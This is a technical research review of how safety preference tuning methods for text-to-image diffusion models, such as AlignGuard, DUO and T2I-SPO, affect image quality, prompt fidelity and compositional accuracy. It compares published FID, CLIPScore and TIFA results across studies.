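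In *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give every training image a quality score and a safety cost. The preferred image in each pair is the one with the higher quality score minus $\lambda$ times its safety cost. When they raised $\lambda$ too far, CLIPScore on COCO captions fell. The images were the same at every $\lambda$ and only the labels changed, so flawed images alone cannot explain the fall. As $\lambda$ grows, safety decides more of the pairs, and the preferred image is more often the one that is less attractive or fits its prompt less well. This applies even to the 2,495 pairs in which both images are harmless, because a tiny difference in estimated risk can outweigh a clear difference in quality.

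### A loss that falls while both images get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the denoising errors on both images rise, and an analysis by Fu and colleagues explains when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the error on the preferred image and on the rejected image, meaning the directions in weight space that increase each error fastest. Training moves the weights against $g_w$ and along $g_l$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on the preferred image changes by about

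$$-\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

If the gradients are at right angles, the last term is zero and the preferred image's error falls. If they point in similar directions, raising the error on the rejected image also raises it on the preferred one. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, and the preferred image's error goes up by $0.6\eta$ even though the gap between the two errors widens as intended.

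The problem can get worse as training continues. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the model's output is proportional to the size of the error, so as the model gets worse at denoising the rejected image, $g_l$ tends to grow and dominate the update. As the gap widens, the sigmoid in the loss shrinks both gradients by the same factor, which slows training without changing the direction of the update.

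Fu and colleagues tested this by scaling down the rejected image's gradient whenever it conflicted with the preferred image's. This change alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic score after tuning from 5.66 to 5.87 and its ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62, which is good evidence that the rejected images had been reducing quality. But ordinary Diffusion-DPO still beat the untuned model (aesthetic score 5.49, ImageReward −0.05) on all five metrics, so after 2,000 training steps the interference had reduced the gain but not eliminated it. With longer training, PickScore and HPSv2 levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

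The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a related failure, in which plain DPO on a large diffusion transformer raised the error on rejected images excessively because squared error has no upper limit. The model's developers added the ordinary denoising errors on both the preferred and rejected images to the loss, which penalizes the model for getting worse at denoising either.

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) reproduced the failure in a toy model that generates points on a plane instead of images. The points formed eight clusters, four of them preferred. Long training with Diffusion-DPO made the model's output collapse, and with a large $\beta$ the probabilities of preferred and rejected points both fell. Training on the preferred points alone was stable, so the rejected points appear to cause the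 failure.

The toy result for $\beta$ is surprising, because a large $\beta$ should keep the model close to the reference. One possible reason is that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, which makes the first updates larger. Liu and colleagues found the usual pattern on real images, where raising $\beta$ from 4,000 to 6,000 improved FID from 73.07 to 70.46 but worsened IP from 0.16 to 0.21.

The other three studies used general preferences or artificial data, so applying their findings to safety pairs is an inference. Results could be worse with safety pairs. In ordinary preference data, people chose the preferred image because it was better, which can offset the interference. AlignGuard's preferred images come from the untuned model itself and offer no such improvement in general quality.

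The other reason is that the two images in a pair are similar. Liu and colleagues wanted them to differ as little as possible, so that training would target only the harmful detail, but similar images tend to have similar gradients. *DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video generators, analyses the case where the preferred and rejected samples share most of their pixels. The loss then rewards the model for denoising the shared pixels well in the preferred sample and badly in the rejected one. If the rejected sample's error on those pixels is larger, it dominates the gradient and the model unlearns real data.

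Language models show the same link. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that links training on pairs of similar responses to a drop in the probability of the preferred response. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, the lost probability must go to other outputs, possibly ones unlike anything in the training data. For an image generator, these could include distorted or oversaturated pictures.

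If dataset designers pair a safe image with a very different unsafe one, the model learns to disregard much of the prompt. But when the two images are very similar, it is harder to train the model to reject the unsafe one without also making it worse at generating the safe one.

### Weights that serve harmful and harmless images alike

A rejected image of a street fight also contains a street, faces and clothing. Raising the model's error on that image can make it worse at drawing these things in harmless images, because it uses the same weights for both.

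The LoRA formula shows how a change spreads. The correction $BAx$ is zero only when all $r$ numbers in $Ax$ are zero. Training does not require this for harmless inputs, so most will receive some correction, though it may be very small. A higher rank allows the LoRA to respond to more features of the input and to make more varied changes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, harmless images got steadily worse as the rank increased:

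| LoRA rank | CLIPScore | FID | IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.87 | 68.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 32.32 | 70.96 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 31.91 | 73.42 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 30.99 | 77.67 | 0.03 |

Between ranks 8 and 16, the model lost almost a point of CLIPScore without becoming any safer, so the extra change to harmless images bought nothing. (The rank-2 model's FID is better than the untuned model's 69.77, which probably reflects chance or a slight change of style.)

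There is direct evidence that training on one kind of harm affects how a model handles other kinds. Before merging the seven LoRAs, Liu and colleagues tested each one on all seven categories of unsafe prompts. Only the hate and violence LoRAs had the lowest IP of the seven on their own category. The hate LoRA had a lower IP than the self-harm LoRA on self-harm prompts (0.16 vs. 0.25) and a lower IP than the sexual LoRA on sexual prompts (0.11 vs. 0.16). The merged model lowered IP from 0.41 to 0.06 on prompts about 200 concepts that were absent from training.

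Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap between categories to shared visual features such as blood, which appears in scenes of both violence and self-harm. This is hard to reconcile with their merging method, which assumes that different neurons handle violent and sexual content. Blood also doesn't easily explain why the hate LoRA did so well on sexual prompts, though Liu and colleagues suggest that hate captions may include sexual slurs. Every LoRA may instead have learned roughly the same shift towards the cheerful scenes in the cleaned captions. Such a shift would lower IP in every category, but it would also change the images produced from harmless prompts, whereas an effect tied to blood would mostly not change them.

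Tests of DUO, an earlier method that uses DPO to unlearn harmful concepts, suggest that safety tuning can change harmless images. Liu and colleagues trained one DUO model against violence and another against nudity. On sexual prompts from CoProV2, the violence model reduced IP from 0.54 to 0.29, while the nudity model reduced it only to 0.42. The violence model also damaged COCO images, with a CLIPScore of 31.29 and an FID of 76.87, whereas the nudity model's scores of 33.38 and 69.96 were almost the same as the untuned model's. Two models are too few to tell whether this happened because violence shares more features with ordinary scenes or because the violence model moved further from the original.

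These effects are probably stronger for harmless prompts that closely resemble the training prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this in a language model after one training step on a single preference pair. The step raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses with similar meanings, but had a negligible effect on unrelated ones. If image generators behave the same way, a harmless picture of a surgeon should change more than one of a giraffe.

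### Flaws in the training images

Many flaws in model-generated images should have little effect on the DPO loss. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws bad hands in both the safe and the unsafe images, the flaw gives neither set an advantage. But systematic differences between the two sets do affect the loss. The instruction to write "very positive" captions probably creates several, such as brighter light, warmer colours and more smiling faces. The model can learn these along with the absence of blood.

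Ruan and colleagues go further, arguing that edited prompts produce low-fidelity pairs, which teach the model to link safety with poor quality. They instead generate each safe image from the unsafe one, using a cleaned prompt as a guide, so that the background, composition and style stay the same. Their tuned model kept higher CLIPScores on harmless prompts than AlignGuard did. But they also changed how they labelled the pairs and augmented difficult examples, so the comparison does not show how much the new images contributed. Their method also makes the images in each pair more alike, which could increase interference between gradients.

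A clearer test of image quality comes from work outside safety. Fu and colleagues report results for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to denoise the preferred images and ignores the rejected ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the aesthetic score from 5.49 to 5.79 and ImageReward from −0.05 to 0.66. On SDXL, a stronger model, it lowered the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 5.97 and ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.85. The simplest explanation is that the preferred images were better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce but worse than what SDXL could. A fixed set of safe images might similarly improve a weaker model and harm a stronger one. AlignGuard avoids part of this problem by having each model generate its own training images.

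The look of the safe training images seems to carry over to harmless prompts, though scores rise in some tests and fall in others. When Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the aesthetic score rose slightly on three sets of harmless prompts while CLIPScore fell. In Liu and colleagues' own study, 23 volunteers rated AlignGuard's images slightly higher than the untuned model's for matching harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues credit the "visually pleasing effects" of the safe training images, although the volunteers were asked to judge how well the images matched the prompts. Lei and colleagues, however, found a lower aesthetic score when they tested AlignGuard on SDXL.

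### An unexplained jump with more data

Liu and colleagues also trained AlignGuard on random subsets of its 15,690 training pairs. The result is relevant to all of these explanations, because a larger dataset includes more cleaned captions and gives the model more chances to separate the harmful detail from everything around it.

| Share of training data | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
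| 10% | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

CLIPScore stays flat as the training data increases to half of the dataset, then jumps by five points. The paper describes an expected decline with smaller datasets but does not explain the jump. IP does not follow a steady trend either, since the model trained on 10% of the data was safer than those trained on 25% or 50%.

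If the jump is real, the models trained on less data would have lost about six points relative to the untuned model, five times the loss with the full dataset. Training on only a few thousand pairs would then probably do serious damage to prompt-following, and AlignGuard's small reported loss would depend on having enough cleaned captions. FID doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how well images match their prompts.

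If every run used the same number of training steps, each pair came up five times as often in the 10% run as in the 50% run, so overfitting would have lowered the 10% run's CLIPScore noticeably more. But the two scores differ by only 0.1. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to produce three nearly identical low scores.

A simpler possibility is that the three smaller runs were scored with a different CLIP model or different captions. Yousaf and colleagues reported a CLIPScore of 26.5 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so 27.3 could mean no loss. Scoring the untuned model and all four tuned models with the same CLIP model and captions would show whether the jump is real.

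## How much quality and prompt-following do preference-tuned models lose?

On harmless prompts, published losses from safety preference tuning range from almost nothing to nearly two CLIPScore points. The size of the loss depends on the method, the base model, the test prompts and, to some extent, who did the testing. Most of the measurements cover Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), AlignGuard, and T2I-SPO, the method Ruan and colleagues trained on combined quality and safety scores.

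### Direct Unlearning Optimization

DUO is the oldest of the three. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) used it to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 unlearn nudity and violence, and describe it as the first use of preference optimization for unlearning. To build a pair, they generate an unsafe image, add a moderate amount of noise and denoise it again, steering away from a word such as "naked" and towards one such as "dressed". This technique, called SDEdit, keeps most of the background and pose.

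In early experiments, the comparison with the reference model in the Diffusion-DPO loss did not protect harmless images well enough. Park and colleagues therefore added a preservation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\|\epsilon_\phi(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, $\epsilon_\phi$ is the frozen model's noise prediction and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the model in training. The term penalizes changes to the model's predictions from pure noise. At lower noise levels, the image still contains traces of the unsafe picture, so keeping the predictions fixed there could preserve the content that training should remove. Sampling starts from pure noise, so the term probably protects an image's coarse composition more than its details.

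When $\beta$ was small and the model could move far from the reference, images from COCO captions became unrecognizable without the term but stayed plausible with it.

For nudity, DUO's reported loss is close to zero. At $\beta=250$, FID on COCO captions rose from 13.52 to 13.59 and CLIPScore fell from 30.95 to 30.84. Park and colleagues also report a CLIPScore of 19.88 at $\beta=500$, but this is probably a misprint, because a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to the original and they describe DUO's scores as comparable with those of other methods.

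Violence was harder to remove without losing image quality. Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA for each, and merged the four. FID was 13.37 at $\beta=1000$, slightly better than the untuned model's, but 18.28 at $\beta=500$. They report that the balance between safety and preservation varied more steeply with $\beta$ for violence than for nudity.

Park and colleagues also plotted a trade-off curve by varying $\beta$ from 100 to 2,000. One axis was the share of attacks that failed to produce unsafe images, and the other was one minus the LPIPS distance between the original and tuned models' images. For nudity, stronger tuning at first makes the model much safer and changes harmless images little, but after a sharp bend in the curve, safety barely improves while the images quickly become less like the originals.

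### The measurements side by side

The table lists score changes from the untuned model on harmless prompts. A rise in FID or a fall in any other score is a loss. The teams used different CLIP models, so their CLIPScore changes are only roughly comparable.

| Tested by | Method | Base model | Prompts | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | DUO, nudity, $\beta=250$ | 1.4 | COCO | +0.07 | −0.11 | – | – |
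| Park and colleagues | DUO, violence, $\beta=1000$ | 1.4 | COCO | −0.15 | – | – | – |
| Park and colleagues | DUO, violence, $\beta=500$ | 1.4 | COCO | +4.76 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | AlignGuard | 1.5 | COCO | +1.19 | −1.20 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | AlignGuard | 2.1 | COCO | +1.54 | −0.86 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | AlignGuard | SDXL | COCO | +6.30 | −0.93 | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | AlignGuard | SDXL | COCO | – | +0.09 | – | −0.53 |
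| Ruan and colleagues | AlignGuard | 1.5 | COCO | – | −0.9 | – | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | AlignGuard | 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | – | −1.6 | −0.267 | +0.04 |
| Ruan and colleagues | AlignGuard | 1.5 | HPD | – | −1.8 | −0.210 | +0.03 |
| Ruan and colleagues | AlignGuard | 1.5 | DrawBench | – | −0.8 | −0.154 | +0.06 |
| Ruan and colleagues | T2I-SPO | 1.5 | COCO | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | T2I-SPO | 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | – | −0.5 | +0.121 | +0.04 |
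| Ruan and colleagues | T2I-SPO | 1.5 | HPD | – | −0.6 | +0.103 | 0.00 |
| Ruan and colleagues | T2I-SPO | 1.5 | DrawBench | – | −0.3 | +0.046 | +0.05 |

### AlignGuard's largest FID loss is on the strongest model

Liu and colleagues tuned three base models and tested each on 3,000 COCO captions. FID rose from 69.77 to 70.96 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 70.45 to 71.99 on version 2.1. It rose more on SDXL, the strongest of the three, from 68.90 to 75.20. CLIPScore fell by similar amounts, from 33.52 to 32.32 on version 1.5, from 34.99 to 34.13 on version 2.1, and from 35.60 to 34.67 on SDXL.

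Changes of one or two points in FID are hard to interpret, since AlignGuard's rank-2 version had a better FID than the untuned model. SDXL's FID rose by 6.30, which is too much to dismiss for that reason. Its CLIPScore fell no more than the other models' did, so the extra damage was probably to the images' look or variety rather than their match with the prompt.

Two other measurements fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues estimated variety from the LPIPS distance between images in 2,100 pairs of outputs. The distance stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL. When Lei and colleagues tested AlignGuard on SDXL, the aesthetic score dropped while CLIPScore held steady.

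It is unclear why SDXL degraded more. Its denoiser is much larger than those of the other two models, so a LoRA of the same rank adds more trainable weights. Raising the rank on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worsened FID, although CLIPScore fell too.

The CLIPScore losses are too large to come from chance variation in the generated images. If single-image scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, the standard error of the difference with 3,000 captions is about 0.09. It is less clear whether a loss of 1.20 is typical of AlignGuard in general or only of one way of assembling it.

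AlignGuard merges its seven LoRAs with a procedure called Co-Merge, which runs a number of unsafe prompts through all of them and counts, for each neuron, which LoRA responds most strongly most often. It then copies that LoRA's neuron into the merged one. Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with other ways of merging and also varied the number of prompts it uses, with these results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

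| Merging method | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| Co-Merge, 10 prompts | 0.08 | 70.73 | 33.35 |
| Co-Merge, 50 prompts | 0.08 | 70.48 | 33.34 |
| Co-Merge, 100 prompts | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Task Vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |

Merging the seven updates can ruin the model by itself. Task Vectors does so, probably because adding the updates together makes the total change far too large. Model Soups averages them and loses almost nothing on harmless captions, but it produces twice as many unsafe images as Co-Merge.

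The published AlignGuard model uses 100 prompts. With 10, it would have lost 0.17 points of CLIPScore instead of 1.20, and its IP would have been 0.08 instead of 0.07. Ordinary COCO captions have an IP of 0.06, so the extra safety matters very little. Either most of the published loss was avoidable, or this CLIPScore can change by a point for reasons that have little to do with safety. Repeating the merge with several different samples of 100 prompts would help show which is true.

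### A re-test by competitors

COCO captions describe everyday photographs, while people often ask image generators for fantasy scenes, portraits and particular art styles. Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard and their competing method, T2I-SPO, on prompts closer to this kind of use. They took 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of requests people typed into a public image generator, and 400 from HPD, another human preference dataset. Another 200 came from DrawBench, which mixes ordinary requests with deliberately difficult ones. They fixed the seeds and generated one image per prompt, or two for HPD.

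AlignGuard did worse than the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every metric that takes the prompt into account. ImageReward fell from 0.161 to −0.106 on Pick-a-Pic, from 0.130 to −0.080 on HPD, and from −0.014 to −0.168 on DrawBench. CLIPScore fell from 27.5 to 25.9 on Pick-a-Pic, from 29.4 to 27.6 on HPD, and from 26.8 to 26.0 on DrawBench. PickScore and HPSv2 also fell on all three sets.

ImageReward is scaled so that scores for individual images have a standard deviation of roughly 1. If that holds here, the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores is about 0.045 with 1,000 images per model and 0.1 with 200. The Pick-a-Pic loss is then about six standard errors, far more than chance would explain, but the DrawBench loss, taken alone, could be due to chance.

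In the same comparison, RECE lost less than AlignGuard on ImageReward and CLIPScore for all three sets. It was also safer on the sexual prompts in I2P, with an IP of 4.7% against AlignGuard's 10.5%. However, RECE is a concept-erasure method, and AlignGuard's training covers seven categories of harm, not only sexual content.

### Prettier and less faithful at once

While the other scores fell, AlignGuard's aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.43 to 5.47 on Pick-a-Pic, from 5.60 to 5.63 on HPD, and from 5.22 to 5.28 on DrawBench. This is possible because the aesthetic predictor receives only the image, not the prompt.

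Suppose a user asks for an abandoned factory at dusk with broken windows and a single crow. The untuned model draws a dim, rather muddy picture that includes everything requested. The tuned model draws a handsome brick building in golden light, with intact windows and no crow. The second picture gets a higher aesthetic score because it is more attractive, but a lower CLIPScore because it matches the prompt less well. ImageReward depends on both attractiveness and fidelity to the prompt, so it rises or falls according to which changes more. It fell with AlignGuard, which suggests that the model lost more in fidelity than it gained, if anything, in attractiveness.

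The "very positive" captions behind AlignGuard's preferred images make such a change plausible.

The aesthetic gains are small enough that some or all of them could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that AlignGuard did not make images less attractive on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lei and colleagues' re-test on SDXL showed nearly the opposite pattern, so both the aesthetic score and CLIPScore are needed to detect both losses.

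### T2I-SPO raises reward scores but lowers CLIPScore

Ruan and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and quality is avoidable and say their method avoids it. Their scores on harmless prompts are for a version called SC-DPO, trained on 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 for harmless ones.

The ImageReward scores support the claim. They rose from 0.161 to 0.282 on Pick-a-Pic, from 0.130 to 0.233 on HPD and from −0.014 to 0.032 on DrawBench. HPSv2 also rose on all three. But CLIPScore fell from 27.5 to 27.0 on Pick-a-Pic, from 29.4 to 28.8 on HPD and from 26.8 to 26.5 on DrawBench. PickScore fell by 0.1 on every set, which is surprising because Ruan and colleagues used a PickScore model to label image quality in T2I-SPO's training data.

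These losses are much smaller than AlignGuard's, and the DrawBench loss could be due to chance. The 0.5-point drop on Pick-a-Pic is about three standard errors, if single-image CLIPScores again vary by about 3.5 points. The method seems to reduce prompt-following slightly while producing images that some reward models score higher. That falls short of the claim of no compromise, but it is still a good result for a safety method.

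The safety pairs could still have reduced image quality or prompt-following even though ImageReward rose, because the 3,000 harmless pairs from Pick-a-Pic train the model toward images people prefer, regardless of safety. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Diffusion-DPO with no safety aim raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward by 0.22, more than T2I-SPO gained on any set. The prompts and training runs differ, so the difference between these gains doesn't measure the effect of the safety pairs. A fair test would train the same base model once on the harmless pairs alone and once on all 10,000 pairs, then compare the results.

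On COCO captions, T2I-SPO's CLIPScore was the same as the untuned model's, at 26.6. The tests of $\lambda$, the weight that Ruan and colleagues give to safety when they label the pairs, show how the loss grows:

| $\lambda$ | IP on I2P | CLIPScore on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.260 | 26.54 |
| 0.15 (default) | 0.221 | 26.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.215 | 25.97 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.15 made the model clearly safer and lowered its score by 0.08 points. Raising it further to 0.25 reduced IP by less than 0.01 and lowered the score by another 0.49 points. That left the score close to AlignGuard's 25.7, which fits Ruan and colleagues' view that a large enough $\lambda$ makes their method similar to AlignGuard.

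DUO's curve has a similar bend, and so do AlignGuard's results when its LoRA rank goes from 8 to 16. In each case, much of the damage to harmless images comes with the last small gain in safety. The damage from preference tuning therefore depends heavily on how far past the bend a developer goes.

### Where self-reported and rival results differ

On COCO captions, AlignGuard's developers and its competitors measured similar losses in CLIPScore. Liu and colleagues, who developed AlignGuard, found a loss of 1.20, and Ruan and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found a loss of 0.9, from 26.6 to 25.7. Ruan and colleagues found larger losses of 1.6 and 1.8 on Pick-a-Pic and HPD, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The choice of prompts therefore seems to explain more of the gap than who ran the tests, though the comparison is approximate because the two groups used different CLIP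 models.

The two teams' results differ much more for the methods they compared with AlignGuard. AlignGuard has the best CLIPScore of the four safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Liu and colleagues' results. In Ruan and colleagues' results, it scores lower than UCE, a concept-erasure method, and slightly lower than the medium setting of SLD, which steers the sampler. UCE lost 1.51 points in Liu and colleagues' test but only 0.2 in Ruan and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues had UCE erase the names of all seven harm categories, and erasing less would probably have lowered its score less.

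FID shows a similar reversal. AlignGuard had the best FID of the safety methods in its developers' test and the worst, 22.3, in its competitors' test, where T2I-SPO scored 19.4. Ruan and colleagues give no FID for the untuned model. They may have used its images as the reference set, in which case their FID measures change from that model rather than realism. LPIPS scores barely differ between the methods, ranging from 0.447 to 0.465.

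Lei and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of AlignGuard's developers, Liu and colleagues. Lei's group found no CLIPScore loss on SDXL, whereas the developers found a loss of 0.93. Lei's group also found their copy of AlignGuard much less safe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than the developers reported. If the tuning had a weaker effect in their tests, that could explain the smaller loss of prompt-following, but not the drop of more than half a point in the aesthetic score on SDXL.

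### Distilled models and newer generators

Many people now run distilled models, which are copies trained to produce an image in 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 or more. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference tuning works on them. They argue that the Diffusion-DPO loss is poorly suited to these models. In an ordinary diffusion model, the squared error in the predicted noise is proportional to the squared error in the predicted clean image, so training on one also trains the other. Some distilled models instead compute the clean image by mixing part of the noisy input back into the prediction, so the two errors are not proportional.

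CePU replaces the noise error with a consistency error. It adds two slightly different amounts of the same noise to an image, has the model predict the clean image from each, and measures the squared distance between the predictions. A preservation term keeps the model's predictions for safe images and safe prompts close to the original model's.

Patel and colleagues removed nudity from two distilled versions of Stable Diffusion, DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo. They trained every preference method on pairs made with SDEdit, so the AlignGuard rows show the effect of its loss function, not its dataset. "Detections removed" is the reduction in the number of exposed body parts NudeNet found in images generated from six sets of unsafe or adversarial prompts. The other columns give results on harmless prompts, with CLIPScore multiplied by 100.

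| Generator | Method | Detections removed | CLIPScore change | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper | Diffusion-DPO | 91.7% | −0.19 | 0.077 |
| DreamShaper | DUO | 90.4% | −0.19 | 0.054 |
| DreamShaper | AlignGuard | 93.0% | −0.34 | 0.101 |
| DreamShaper | CePU | 95.8% | −0.21 | 0.083 |
| SD-Turbo | Diffusion-DPO | 93.2% | −0.29 | 0.157 |
| SD-Turbo | DUO | 88.8% | −0.15 | 0.084 |
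| SD-Turbo | AlignGuard | 98.2% | −0.33 | 0.137 |
| SD-Turbo | CePU | 99.3% | −0.10 | 0.079 |

The older losses worked better here than one would expect from Patel and colleagues' argument, removing about 90% or more of nudity detections. AlignGuard also lost only about a third of a point of CLIPScore, compared with roughly a point on COCO captions in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of the difference may be because this version had to remove only nudity. DUO changed harmless images less than AlignGuard did on both generators but also left more nudity, so the two may be at different points on similar trade-off curves.

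These averages can hide large losses on prompts close to the removed concept. In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues trained DreamShaper-V8-LCM to stop drawing Angelina Jolie, then asked for other celebrities and checked whether a face classifier recognized them. It did so 68% of the time for the untuned model. After tuning, the rate was 55% with CePU, 33% with AlignGuard, 26% with DUO and 9% with Diffusion-DPO. Images for prompts that named nobody hardly changed, with an LPIPS of 0.10 or less for all four methods. Removing an identity is a different task from removing unsafe content, but the same training losses could similarly degrade images for harmless prompts close to an unsafe concept.

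All of these teams worked with Stable Diffusion or models distilled from it, so their figures are a weak guide to newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Those models use flow matching, in which the noisy image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and the network predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$ instead of the noise. Because $\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v$, the squared error in the noise equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. The two errors are therefore proportional at each noise level, so switching to velocity prediction does not cause the mismatch that Patel and colleagues describe, and developers can adapt the Diffusion-DPO loss by reweighting it. This relationship does not predict how much harmless images would degrade. AlignGuard's results on SDXL give some reason to expect that stronger base models would lose more visual quality, but those results cover only one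 method on one model.

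## Does safety tuning weaken counting, attributes and spatial relations?

A model that still makes attractive, realistic pictures may draw two dogs when the prompt asks for three. Tests that check the contents of each image can detect such errors, but researchers have mostly applied them to concept erasure and text-encoder tuning. For preference tuning, the main evidence is Yousaf and colleagues' test of AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

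### AlignGuard's losses on TIFA

On TIFA, which uses questions to check each image against its prompt, the untuned model scored 79.1 and AlignGuard scored 75.9. Yousaf and colleagues describe the drop of 3.2 as relative, but it is in points, and the relative drop is 4.0%. The 3.2-point drop means roughly 830 more wrong answers out of 25,829. It is several times the standard error of about 0.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

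Liu and colleagues, who developed AlignGuard, measured a CLIPScore loss of only 0.86 on the same base model. They say the method prevents unsafe images without affecting what the model can generate from safe prompts. The TIFA loss is moderate, but it contradicts this claim.

The loss also varies between categories. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the number of questions in each category, so the effect of chance on each score can be estimated. They wrote two questions about each element of a prompt, then removed unreliable ones. The standard errors below assume that the two questions about an element are always either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly.

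| Category | Questions | Untuned 2.1 | AlignGuard | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 2,851 | 72.3 | 66.9 | −5.4 | 1.7 |
| Materials | 209 | 87.6 | 83.3 | −4.3 | 4.9 |
| Animals and people | 3,501 | 87.2 | 83.4 | −3.8 | 1.2 |
| Attributes | 3,399 | 78.4 | 74.8 | −3.6 | 1.5 |
| Objects | 7,854 | 82.1 | 78.8 | −3.3 | 0.9 |
| Spatial relations | 2,265 | 56.0 | 53.7 | −2.3 | 2.1 |
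| Food | 911 | 85.8 | 83.5 | −2.3 | 2.4 |
| Colours | 1,743 | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 | 1.9 |
| Locations | 1,840 | 90.9 | 89.7 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Shapes | 69 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Counting | 986 | 69.7 | 70.8 | +1.1 | 2.9 |

AlignGuard's clearest losses are in activities, animals and people, objects, and attributes. Counting did not get measurably worse, though this test could have missed a real drop of three or four points. The evidence on spatial relations and colours is inconclusive.

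AlignGuard's training data may explain why activities suffered most. Many of its unsafe captions describe people doing something, such as bullies surrounding a frightened girl in a locker room. Training the model to reject these images could also make it worse at drawing harmless actions with similar poses and groups of people.

### What FID and CLIPScore missed

The main comparison by Yousaf and colleagues covers eight existing safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of the methods uses preference pairs. DES, AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP tune the text encoder. RECE, MACE and STEREO erase concepts by changing the denoiser's weights, and SLD steers the sampler. All eight ran with 50 sampling steps and a guidance strength of 7.5. The attack success rate (ASR) below is an average over four sets of adversarial prompts and one set of ordinary sexual prompts.

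| Method | Part it changes | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.4 | – | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| SLD | Sampling | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
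| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

The central example is DES, which moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones. It lowered the model's TIFA score by 4.7 points, or 6.2%, and its score on food questions from 84.1 to 71.1. The usual measures show almost none of this loss, since FID is better than the untuned model's and CLIPScore is only one point lower. Yousaf and colleagues call this gap between the measures an "illusion of high utility".

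The case against relying on FID is strong, and other tests of erasure support it. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 18.48 for AdvUnlearn, against 17.87 for the untuned model, but AdvUnlearn's average score on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of attributes, relations and counts, was 36.6% lower. EAP, another erasure method, had a slightly better FID than the untuned model but scored 6.7% lower on the same benchmark.

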